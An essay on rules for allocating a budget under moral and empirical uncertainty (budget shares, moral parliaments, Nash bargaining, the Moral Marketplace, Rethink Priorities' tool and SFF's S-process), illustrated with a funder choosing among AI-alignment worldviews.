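Budget shares can't settle a choice between indivisible options. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it, but you can't divide the push between the theories. An AI company deciding whether to release a model faces the same difficulty.

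Sometimes a split is possible but disastrous. In the Mining Safari case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. You are evenly divided between a theory that counts every animal equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the canaries is best on the first theory, and saving the giraffes is best on the second. If you divide the bricks between the shafts, debris washes into both and every animal dies, which is the worst result on either theory. Fixed shares can also waste money by funding projects that cancel each other out, a problem that bargaining rules try to solve.

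One way to apply shares to an indivisible choice is to draw lots. Sempere quotes a proposal under which someone with 20% credence in a moral theory follows it in a randomly chosen 20% of cases. He thinks this also produces inconsistent exchange rates. If returns are proportional, a single draw for the funder's whole budget, with odds of 20%, 50% and 30%, has the same expected value as splitting it, 6.59 units. If returns diminish, drawing lots is worse. Drawing lots also means accepting a 10% chance of pushing George. Among Kaczmarek and colleagues, one finds randomising plausible in such a case and another finds it wildly unattractive.

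A group can divide its people among worldviews instead of drawing lots. In his exchange with Ngo, Shah imagined the alignment community acting as a single agent that sends 10% of newcomers to fellowships at MIRI and the rest elsewhere. If it raised MIRI's weight to 20%, it would send twice as many people there. No newcomer would have to split their career between worldviews, and the community as a whole would still divide its effort according to its credences.

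### What the cap costs if the hard-alignment view is right

Chappell defends shares as protection against human error. People are bad at spotting the flaw in a clever argument, so a worldview that didn't deserve a share may still get one. Fixed shares limit that worldview to a small part of the budget, when expected value could have given it everything. He admits that the allocation is somewhat arbitrary, and that he doesn't know how to make the shares respond to stakes without letting the highest-stakes view take over the budget.

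For the funder, the protection is worth having only if the estimate of the campaign's stakes is far too high. Let *S* be the true stakes of the hard-alignment view. With proportional returns, giving everything to the campaign has an expected value of 0.2*S*, and splitting by credence has one of 0.04*S* + 2.59. The split is better only if *S* is below about 16, so the funder's estimate of 100 would have to be more than six times too high. An error of that size is quite possible, because the estimate depends on guesses about how governments would respond to a campaign that nobody has run at this scale.

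For this funder, shares limit the benefits of good reasoning as much as the damage from bad reasoning, although Chappell says they limit the benefits less. The hard-alignment view gets a fifth of the money whether or not it is right. If it is right, the split does 20 units of good instead of 100, and the other $80 million does nothing. With proportional returns, the campaign would lower the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points instead of the 0.75 in the earlier illustration.

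The loss is smaller if returns diminish. If, as Karnofsky guesses, ten times the money does twice the good, a fifth of the budget would do about 62% as much good as all of it. But a treaty campaign may need a minimum scale to have any influence. If that took $50 million, the campaign's $20 million would also be wasted, and the funder would have done no good in the case where the money mattered most.

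## Bargaining between worldviews

When each worldview is assigned a fixed share of the budget, two shares can fund projects that work against each other. They can also fund each worldview's first choice when pooling the money on a shared second choice would be better by the standards of both. Bargaining rules start from the same credences but let imaginary delegates for the worldviews make deals.

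### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a "moral parliament", an idea he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. A small group of delegates can still win on the issues most important to them by giving way on others. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing existential risk.

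In an ordinary vote, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom avoids this by supposing that the delegates wrongly believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes even a small group's votes worth bargaining for. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so you never end up acting on an option that hardly anyone supported.

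Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop this version and illustrate it with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view on which pigs matter but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% in a view on which all animals matter, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% is in a view that forbids only pork.

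Under the favourite-theory rule, Kira eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, a tenth strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Their prediction is plausible, but it is a guess about how the delegates would bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt complain that the parliamentary model is too loosely specified for anyone to predict its behaviour.

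In the worked example, the parliament has 20 delegates for the hard-alignment view, 50 for the iterative view and 30 for the normal-technology view. Suppose they vote on which agenda should get the whole $100 million, and no compromise is available. Each group votes for its own agenda, so research, the iterative view's agenda, wins with 50 votes, as it does under the favourite-theory rule. The delegates' mistaken belief about the rules affects the outcome only if they can make a deal.

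### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash gave an exact answer in 1950 to the question of which deal two parties should reach. Let *u*₁(*a*) be the value of deal *a* to the first party, and *d*₁ the value to that party of the disagreement point, meaning what happens if there is no deal. Define *u*₂(*a*) and *d*₂ in the same way for the second party. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

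(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂).

With more parties, the product has one bracket for each. Multiplying the gains favours deals that share them fairly evenly. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a deal that gives each of two parties a gain of 4 scores 16, while one with gains of 2 and 6 scores 12.

Nash showed that this is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- Changing the units in which a party measures value doesn't change the deal.
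- No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

The proof for two parties assumes that they can mix deals, for example by dividing money between them. The first condition lets us choose units in which each party gains exactly 1 from the deal with the highest product. No available deal has gains adding up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal into the highest-product deal would raise the product. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the parties would be in identical positions and so would gain equally, and they would gain 1 each because the second condition rules out waste. Restricting the options to the deals actually available removes only options the parties didn't choose, so they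 still gain 1 each.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt the formula to moral uncertainty by raising each theory's bracket to the power of the credence in it, *p*ᵢ. The agent then chooses the option that maximises

Π (*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *d*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ,

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the theories. A theory with more credence gets more bargaining power. Splitting a theory into two identical copies changes nothing, because *x*^0.2 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.5. The favourite-theory rule fails this test.

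The hardest part of applying the formula is choosing the disagreement point. When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, but nothing in particular happens when imaginary delegates fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities. One is the worst result each theory could get from the available options. Another is the result of drawing lots, with odds equal to the credences, and acting on the winning theory. A third is the result of doing nothing. The choice matters because a party that loses little if the talks fail can hold out for better terms.

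### When opposed spending cancels out

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a case they call Procreation to show what a deal can achieve. Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in two moral theories. On total utilitarianism, she should fund a fertility programme, because more happy people make the world better. On anti-natalism, she should fund contraception, because creating people harms them. If she gives half to each, the births caused by one half offset the births prevented by the other, and on both theories she might as well have done nothing. Giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, has some value on both theories, so a deal to fund it would be better on both than splitting the money.

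Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the value of her donations is

- 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism;
- −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism.

Without a deal, *f* and *c* are both 0.5, and the value is 0 on each theory. The Nash solution therefore maximises the product of the two expressions. If *x* stands for 10*f* − 10*c*, the product is

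(3*m* + *x*)(3*m* − *x*) = 9*m*² − *x*².

This is highest when *x* is 0 and *m* is 1, so all the money goes to malaria and the donations are worth 3 on each theory. Neither delegate would do this alone, because whatever the other does, each gets more from a dollar spent moving fertility in the direction it prefers than from a dollar for bed nets. They both gain only if each can rely on the other to stop spending on fertility.

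Happier Lives Institute points out that very unequal shares can prevent such a deal. If one side has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer side may prefer to fund its own project and let the other cancel out a tiny part of it. This is true of a deal that sends all the money to the compromise, but a smaller deal may still be possible. Suppose Jane has 80% credence in total utilitarianism. Without a deal, her donations are worth 6 on that theory and −6 on anti-natalism. Giving everything to malaria would be worth only 3 to the utilitarian, who would refuse. But if each side moves 20% of the total budget to malaria, the values rise to 7.2 and −4.8. The Nash solution gives malaria slightly more, about 44%, and fertility the other 56%.

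Similarly, in AI policy, the funder could spend its hard-alignment share on a halt campaign and its iterative share on lobbying against it. Moving at least some of that money to something valuable under both worldviews would be better according to each.

### The Moral Marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues build their own approach, the Moral Marketplace, around a disagreement point that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had not considered. Each theory has a delegate who owns a share of your resources equal to your credence in that theory. The delegates can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. If they make no contracts, you spend your resources in proportion to your credences. Delegates depart from this default only when a deal benefits everyone who signs it.

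This explains why Jane should split her money between deworming and soup kitchens in Torn Up, where the two delegates have nothing to offer each other, but not between fertility and contraception in Procreation. The explanation will appeal most to people who already think splitting is right, because the marketplace assumes proportional ownership from the start.

The marketplace handles indivisible choices by giving each delegate a lottery ticket for control of the decision, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory, and letting the delegates make contracts before the draw. In Mining Safari, where two theories disagree about whether to save giraffes or canaries, a fair draw between the theories' first choices is worth 15 on the theory that counts all the animals equally and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither mineshaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 and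 9. (Kaczmarek and colleagues list 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors they describe, but both pairs are higher than the draw's values.) The delegates therefore agree to block neither shaft instead of holding the draw.

Sometimes no deal is possible, as when the only question is whether to push George in front of the trolley. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that you could then skip the draw and do whatever it would most probably have selected. If you have 90% credence that pushing him is wrong, you don't push him. But theories with less credence then have no influence unless they have something to trade. An AI company using this method to decide whether to release a model would follow the worldview with more credence, however high the stakes were according to the other one.

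### An agenda that two worldviews can share

The worked example has so far left no room for deals because each worldview values only its own agenda. Suppose we add a fourth agenda, detecting deception in AI models. The hard-alignment and iterative views each rate it 90% as good as their own agenda, dollar for dollar, and the normal-technology view sees no value in it. The 90% is invented, but both views might value this work because MIRI distrusts good behaviour in tests, and people who improve models step by step need to know when a model is hiding a failure.

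Fixed shares of $20 million, $50 million and $30 million give the hard-alignment view 20% of what the full budget could do for it, and the iterative view 50%. If the delegates for those two views pool their $70 million to fund work on detecting deception, each gets 63% (0.9 × 70). This is also the Nash solution for the two of them, because it maximizes the product of their gains. Moving $1 million back to research would lower that product, since the iterative view would gain 0.1 percentage points and the hard-alignment view would lose 0.9.

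The normal-technology delegate still has $30 million and spends it on resilience. In a marketplace, the other two don't need its permission. But if a deal requires everyone's consent, this delegate can demand a price for it. Let *s* be the number of millions spent on detecting deception, with the rest going to resilience. The Nash solution maximises

(0.9*s* − 20)(0.9*s* − 50)(70 − *s*),

which gives *s* = 63.4 and leaves $36.6 million for resilience. The normal-technology delegate gains $6.6 million for its agenda simply by agreeing not to block the deal.

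The table compares these results with two others in which each delegate has bargaining power in proportion to credence, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Spending is in millions of dollars, and the last two columns show what each view gets as a share of the most the full budget could do for it. The campaign gets nothing in any row.

| Who must agree, and what happens otherwise | Detecting deception | Research | Resilience | Hard alignment | Iterative |
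|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two delegates, equal power; fixed shares | 70 | 0 | 30 | 63% | 63% |
| All three, equal power; fixed shares | 63.4 | 0 | 36.6 | 57% | 57% |
| All three, power by credence; fixed shares | 57.8 | 6.9 | 35.3 | 52% | 59% |
| All three, power by credence; no money spent | 70 | 0 | 30 | 63% | 63% |

The funder's beliefs about AI are the same in every row. The third row arguably counts credence twice, first in each delegate's share of the money and then in its bargaining power. The second row gives all delegates equal power, so splitting a worldview can change the result. If the iterative view sends two identical delegates who share its $50 million, spending on detecting deception rises from $63.4 million to $65.5 million. Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal powers and call the difference unimportant for their purposes. The effect of splitting is small here, but it gives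 advocates a reason to divide their view into several.

The parliament gives another result. The hard-alignment and iterative delegates together have 70 votes. They think this gives them a 70% chance of winning, so a deal to vote for detecting deception is worth 0.9 × 70% = 63% to each of them, the same as in the marketplace. But in fact the option with the most votes always wins, so detecting deception gets all $100 million and resilience gets nothing.

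### Comparison with expected value

If returns are proportional, giving the whole budget to detecting deception has an expected value of 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 9 = 22.5 units, compared with 20 for the campaign. A funder who maximises expected value would therefore also choose the shared agenda and give it all $100 million. The marketplace deal, with $70 million for detecting deception and $30 million for resilience, has an expected value of 15.84 units, more than twice the 6.59 units from fixed shares.

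The two rules respond differently when the hard-alignment stakes, *S*, change. The expected value is 0.18*S* + 4.5 for detecting deception and 0.2*S* for the campaign, so once *S* passes 225, maximizing expected value moves all the money from the shared agenda to the campaign. The delegates would still agree on the same $70 million if *S* were 225 billion. At *S* = 1,000, their deal would yield about 129 units in expectation, while giving everything to the campaign would yield 200.

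Newberry and Ord consider the parliament's search for compromises an advantage. They argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to select extreme options, and selects a compromise only for a narrow range of credences and exchange rates between theories. The range narrows as the compromise gets worse. If detecting deception, the compromise here, is rated at 90%, it has the highest expected value for hard-alignment stakes between about 3 and 225. At 60%, the range is about 17 to 37.5.

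The delegates would still make a deal at 60%, though a smaller one. The hard-alignment delegate would put in its whole $20 million and the iterative delegate about $21.7 million. This would raise the hard-alignment delegate's result from 20% to about 25% and the iterative delegate's from 50% to about 53%. At 50% or below, no deal can help both of them.

Newberry and Ord also want the parliament to be able to choose compromises so weak that maximising expected choiceworthiness would never select them. This makes sense for indivisible choices, but not for a funder who can split the money. If each view values a shared project at 40% of its favourite agenda, dividing the money equally between the two favourites gives each view 50%.

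### Why stakes matter within a worldview but not between worldviews

Suppose anti-natalism's values in Procreation were ten times larger and total utilitarianism's were unchanged. Anti-natalism's bracket in the formula, and therefore the product, would be ten times larger for every possible division of the money, so the same division would still maximise the product. This is why a delegate gains nothing by declaring that everything is a thousand times more important than the other delegates think, and why bargaining needs no common scale.

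A delegate can still care more about one decision than another, and this affects the deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense morality. Each cell below gives the value on total utilitarianism first, then the value on common-sense morality.

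| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Total utilitarianism gives great weight to where the money goes and little to the killing, while common-sense morality does the reverse. If the delegates bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the one that matters less to its theory. Jenny then lets two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on each theory.

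The halt campaign could gain influence in the same way. Suppose the funder controls a research budget and sits on a committee that advises a government on AI treaties. The hard-alignment delegate might trade its share of the budget for control of the committee seat, if the iterative delegate cares much more about the money. This influence comes from how the hard-alignment delegate ranks its own priorities, so it would be the same whether the stakes under its view were 100 or 100 billion.

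### Ngo's proposal to combine policies

Ngo applies a similar idea to worldviews that differ about facts. He proposes first estimating how useful each worldview's advice is. You then work out a policy, or overall plan of action, for each worldview and identify the decisions that matter most according to it. Finally, you combine the policies, giving each worldview the most influence over those decisions. In the MIT example, both worldviews imply that you shouldn't put much effort into the application, so any reasonable combination of their policies does too.

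Ngo's simplest method for spending decisions is to give each worldview a share of the budget. He argues that half the money usually does much more than half the good that all of it would, since each share can go to what its worldview ranks highest, though this depends on diminishing returns. He acknowledges that policies can be harder to combine than credences. If one worldview favors turning left, another favors turning right, and the choice is crucial according to both, then the result will be terrible by the standards of one of them. He thinks real situations usually offer more than two options. That is often true of a research budget but less often of a vote on a treaty.

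Ngo also imagines the worldviews bargaining before they know which world they will end up in. Each would trade away influence over worlds it considers unlikely. Suppose the funder has $100 million now and will have another $100 million in ten years. The hard-alignment delegate is sure that the later money will come too late, while the iterative delegate values a dollar equally at either time. The hard-alignment delegate can therefore offer its $20 million of later money for some of the iterative delegate's current money. Under the Nash solution, the hard-alignment delegate gets $10 million in return, which raises its current spending from $20 million to $30 million. The iterative delegate's total across both periods rises from $100 million to $110 million.

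The funder has a good reason to approve of this deal, even though it exists only because the delegates disagree about the future, like the duel between two gentlemen who are each sure of winning. If the hard-alignment view is right, only current money is useful to it. If the iterative view is right, the funder gets an extra $10 million of research over the ten years. However, the funder has to keep the promise in ten years' time, even if the hard-alignment view looks much more credible by then.

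Disagreement about facts may also solve a problem that Happier Lives Institute raises about learning. A theory's delegate will oppose gathering information that is likely to reduce your credence in the theory, because the delegate would lose resources. The problem is serious if the delegates know which way the evidence will go. But a delegate who is sure of a factual worldview expects good evidence to support it. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence, and an experiment has an 80% chance of supporting whichever is right. Each delegate expects its share of the budget to rise from 50% to 68%, so both will be willing to pay for the experiment.

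Ngo worries that this kind of bargaining is too complicated. Good negotiators need to understand one another's positions, but he proposed combining policies for cases where we can't understand other worldviews well enough to merge them. He still expects rough deals over a handful of decisions to work better than merging beliefs, because people have an intuitive sense of what a fair compromise is.

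### Fanaticism and attitudes to risk

Bargaining resists fanaticism, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that fanaticism returns with some disagreement points. Suppose you have 99% credence in a theory that values option A at 10, option B at 9, and a breakdown in bargaining at −1,000. You have 1% credence in a theory that values B at 1, and both A and a breakdown at 0. If bargaining power is proportional to credence, the Nash solution is B for certain. The first theory's delegate concedes completely because its theory rates a breakdown so badly, even though the breakdown is imaginary.

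The Moral Marketplace avoids this result because the delegates fall back on a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of B. Any change would make one of them worse off, so they have nothing to negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found it unclear whether the conditions for fanaticism arise in real cases, since this depends partly on the choice of disagreement point.

Their objection about risk applies more widely. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, weighted by credence:

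Σ *p*ᵢ log(*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *d*ᵢ).

Because a logarithm rises more and more slowly, the rule is averse to risk about which theory is right. It isn't averse to risk within a theory, because each *u*ᵢ is already an average over what might happen if that theory is right. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories, and one option is worth 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Another option is a fair coin toss between that outcome and one worth 1 on the first theory and 2 on the second, so it is worth 1.5 on average on both. If a breakdown in bargaining is worth 0 on each theory, the product of the two values is 2 for the first option and 2.25 for the coin toss, so the bargaining rule selects the coin toss. The two options have the same expected value.

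For the same reason, if returns are proportional, the rule ranks splitting the budget by credence and drawing lots for all of it equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to draw lots. If they are right, bargaining doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

The distinction between the two kinds of risk is harder to defend for alignment. With moral theories, the funder can put uncertainty about facts inside each theory and uncertainty about values between them. But whether present safety methods will work on stronger models is a question of fact wherever the funder puts it. Suppose the funder leaves out the shared agenda and gives the hard-alignment and iterative views a single delegate, who has 70% of the credence and is unsure which view is right. The hard-alignment view has two-sevenths of that credence and the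 iterative view has five-sevenths. The campaign is then worth 28.6 units to this delegate and research is worth 7.1, so the whole $70 million goes to the campaign. With separate delegates, the campaign gets $20 million. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the hard-alignment stakes affect the split only when the two views share a delegate.

### How to group decisions

Jenny's case also shows what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. If her delegates bargain over one decision at a time, they have nothing to trade, so a fair coin settles each decision. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on each theory. If the delegates bargained over both decisions together, they could get a value of 9 on each theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer however Jenny groups the decisions, provided that both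 theories treat the two issues as separable.

In principle, the delegates should settle every decision of your life at once, but nobody can do that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament has the same problem and recommend using common sense to decide when to convene it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping isn't arbitrary, because your options are the plans you can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her questions together, so she should. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the delegates needn't consider one. Kaczmarek and colleagues also point out that expected-value rules that rescale each theory's values have a small-worlds problem of their own.

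This reply works well for Jenny but is less helpful to a funder whose ability to decide depends on how the organisation works. If the board approves one grant at a time, the hard-alignment delegate can't give up ten small research grants in exchange for one large campaign, but that trade is possible if the board approves a five-year plan. Two boards with the same beliefs and budget could therefore fund different things, although a funder could reduce the problem by planning further ahead.

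Happier Lives Institute describes the same issue for a student choosing a career, who has 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that reducing poverty is. If the student decides on career and donations separately, they might split each 60/40, which is impractical for a career. If delegates for the two views negotiate over both decisions together, the student can specialise in one field and donate more to the other.

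### Threats and dishonest bargaining

Ngo mentions that the delegates might threaten each other. A threat works by making the disagreement point worse for the other side. In the earlier example without a shared agenda, the hard-alignment delegate has $20 million, the iterative delegate has $50 million, and they have no reason to trade. The hard-alignment delegate could threaten to spend its money on lawsuits that would wipe out $30 million worth of research. If the talks then failed, the campaign would get nothing and research would get the equivalent of $20 million. With *h* million dollars for the campaign and 70 − *h* for research, the Nash solution maximises *h*(50 − *h*). This gives the campaign $25 million, $5 million more than without the threat.

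The funder has no reason to reward this, because both delegates represent the funder's own beliefs. Ngo assumes that the worldviews negotiate in good faith. In the marketplace, the funder could require each delegate to fall back on what its worldview sincerely recommends. This would allow spending on contraception in Procreation, which anti-natalism would recommend even without bargaining, but rule out lawsuits chosen only for leverage.

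Happier Lives Institute also considers the possibility that the view with more credence imposes its choice. It expects this to be rare, because the weaker view could refuse to cooperate later, when the stronger one needs its help.

Dishonesty is more of a problem when real people supply the numbers, because a funder can't stipulate that advisers are honest, as Newberry and Ord can with imaginary delegates. Suppose the iterative view's advisers rate detecting deception at 75% of the value of their own research, but really think it is 90%. The Nash solution for the two delegates then puts about $51 million into detecting deception and $19 million into research. By the advisers' true estimate, the iterative view's result rises from 63% to about 65%. The hard-alignment view's result falls from 63% to 46%. Advisers can therefore gain by understating how much they value a compromise, although they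 gain nothing by inflating all of their view's stakes.

### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Their main reasons were how bargaining handles risk and the problem of grouping decisions. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it resists fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they are more favourable to bargaining and call it an open question which approach is better.

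The rival method they had in mind rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have a similar spread. The alignment worldviews mostly share a scale already, so the funder also has to compare bargaining with ordinary expected value, which keeps the information about stakes that both bargaining and rescaling discard.

Happier Lives Institute tentatively prefers bargaining, but one of its arguments favours expected value for this funder. It compares two alternatives to saving one life for certain. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is certain to convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If it is true, the conversion would be as good as saving a billion lives. To the institute, choosing the first doesn't seem to be a mistake, but choosing the second does. With the first, you know the prize is valuable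 but doubt that you will get it, whereas with the second you doubt that the prize is worth anything. The halt campaign is like the first, because the funder doesn't doubt that preventing extinction would be valuable.

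## How the rules have been applied

Rethink Priorities built a web program, the Moral Parliament Tool, that runs several of these rules on the same inputs. Funders of alignment research use other methods. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its method in enough detail to compare it with the four rules.

### How the Tool scores a project

In the Tool, a worldview is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for the weight it gives to different kinds of animals, to present and future people, and to pleasure, flourishing and justice. Other settings cover attitudes to risk and whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones. The Tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and is very averse to risk.

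Each project also has a list of numbers showing the share of its benefits that goes to each category. A project's scale is the good it would do if it succeeded and you cared fully about everything it did. Suppose 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals, and a worldview assigns a weight of 1 to humans and 0.5 to birds and mammals. Then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the project keeps 95% of its scale under that worldview when only beneficiaries are considered. The Tool makes similar adjustments for the other categories, and for the chance that the project fails, backfires or does extremely well.

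The user assigns delegates to each worldview in proportion to credence, then picks a rule. The choices include expected choiceworthiness, the favourite-theory rule, Nash bargaining, three voting systems and maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible. Moral Marketplace divides the money among the worldviews and spends each share according to that worldview. It leaves out the contracts that Kaczmarek and colleagues allow, so it amounts to the budget-shares rule.

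### The same inputs under different rules

Rethink Priorities used the Tool to model the effective altruism community. It took rough weights from a 2019 survey in which 67% of respondents identified as utilitarians, so two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. A quarter of these utilitarians cared only about preventing suffering. The remaining delegates included a large group of egalitarians, who stood in for people who focus on animals. The delegates chose among nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

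| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health |
| Budget shares | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Very close to budget shares |

The first two rules both favoured large projects because the most common worldview in this parliament also places the most value on such projects. In the worked example, the two rules give different results because the iterative view has the most credence but the hard-alignment view has the highest stakes. Their partial agreement here is therefore no reason to expect similar results on alignment.

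Another run of the Tool divided money among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Half the worldviews used Rethink Priorities' estimates of each animal's capacity for welfare, and the other half used much lower estimates based on features such as neuron counts. The scores below are each estimate multiplied by the number of animals that $1 million would help, before adjusting for risk or the chance that an animal isn't sentient.

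| Animal | Number helped | Score on the higher estimates | Score on the lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 23 million | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 200 million | 0.57 million |

Under maximin, all the money went to chickens, while two voting systems that allowed only one animal to be picked led to shrimp. Budget shares spread the money fairly evenly, and when the delegates could bargain, they moved the money for fish to the other three animals.

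Maximin selects the allocation recommended by the worldviews with the lower estimates, which have the least at stake, because they are the least satisfied however the money is split. Even if all of it goes to chickens, they get a score of 1.85 million and the others get 23 million. Expected value averages the scores, so the worldviews with the highest stakes dominate the result. With equal credences and logarithmic returns, the unadjusted scores would send 95% of the money to shrimp and insects and about 5% to chickens.

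The rules gave more similar results when every project had the same scale. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* applied them to funding for infectious disease, with six worldviews weighted equally. Expected choiceworthiness gave slightly more than half the money to vaccine projects, and two voting systems also chose a vaccine project. Only maximin leaned towards antiviral drugs, which two of the six worldviews strongly preferred. This fits the earlier finding that expected value and budget shares differ most when stakes are unequal, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single run with different worldviews.

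Rethink Priorities also tested the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. It is the closest project in the Tool to a halt campaign. With all the worldviews given equal representation, the project did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. With its scale multiplied by ten, it did well under the first two but still badly under approval voting.

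The bargaining outcome changed because only one project's value rose, so many delegates came to prefer that project to their other options and bargained for it. Multiplying all of a worldview's values by ten would have gained its delegate nothing. The change did not sway delegates for a worldview that ignores future people, because protecting those people has no value under that worldview at any scale.

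### Why the Tool doesn't settle the alignment case

The makers chose the inputs, and they chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. A sensible ranking from a run is therefore not independent evidence that the ranking is right. The makers also report spending many hours on the numbers and finding it hard to agree.

A bigger difficulty for the funder is that the Tool keeps a project's scale the same for every worldview. Its delegates therefore agree about what a project would achieve but disagree about how much it matters, whereas Soares and Hubinger share a goal but expect different results from the same campaign.

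The closest published application is Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, in which the worldviews differ over strategy. The "AI Elites" worldview favors a small number of highly committed people working mainly on AI safety, while another favors a mass movement. The model gives its five projects similar scales, which Rethink Priorities calls unrealistic. It publishes no allocation and does not endorse the model's conclusions.

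A user could still enter the worked example through a workaround. The Tool accepts custom categories, so the user could create one for each alignment worldview and set each worldview to value only its own category. If the user then gave the campaign, research and resilience scales of 100, 10 and 1, the scores would match the stakes in the example. This treats a belief about whether safety methods will work as if it were a value. The funder would also still have to supply the figure of 100, the number most in doubt.

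### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led an early investment in Anthropic. Tallinn delegates much of the choice to a changing group of people called recommenders. The fund's method is the S-process, short for "simulation process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes roughly as follows:

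1. Each recommender studies the applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding.
2. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. A program has the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a recommender's next slice of money goes wherever that person's curves show the most good.
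4. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the program runs again.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

In an invented example of how the turns work, recommender A favours a halt campaign and recommender B favours interpretability. Neither sees any value in the other's favourite, but both see value in a project to monitor AI hardware. Each directs $3 million, in slices of $1 million.

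| Value of each successive $1 million | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, according to A | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Monitoring, according to A | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability, according to B | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Monitoring, according to B | 8 | 4 | 1 |

A gives $1 million to the campaign, and B gives $1 million to interpretability. On the next turn, A funds monitoring because it values the first million there at 8 and a second million for the campaign at 7. B gives another million to interpretability. On the last turn, A gives a second million to the campaign. B gives a second million to monitoring because it values that at 4 and a third million for interpretability at 3. Each project ends up with $2 million, and each recommender values the result at 28.

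A could do better by being dishonest. If A reports valuing the first million for monitoring at 5 instead of 8, A spends all three turns on the campaign and B pays for the monitoring. The campaign gets $3 million, interpretability $2 million and monitoring $1 million. This is worth 31 by A's true values, while B's total falls to 24. The delegates in the bargaining examples had the same incentive to understate how much they valued a compromise. Zvi (2026), who has been a recommender four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but says they can't do it without being obvious and that honest participation works well enough.

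### Which rule it resembles

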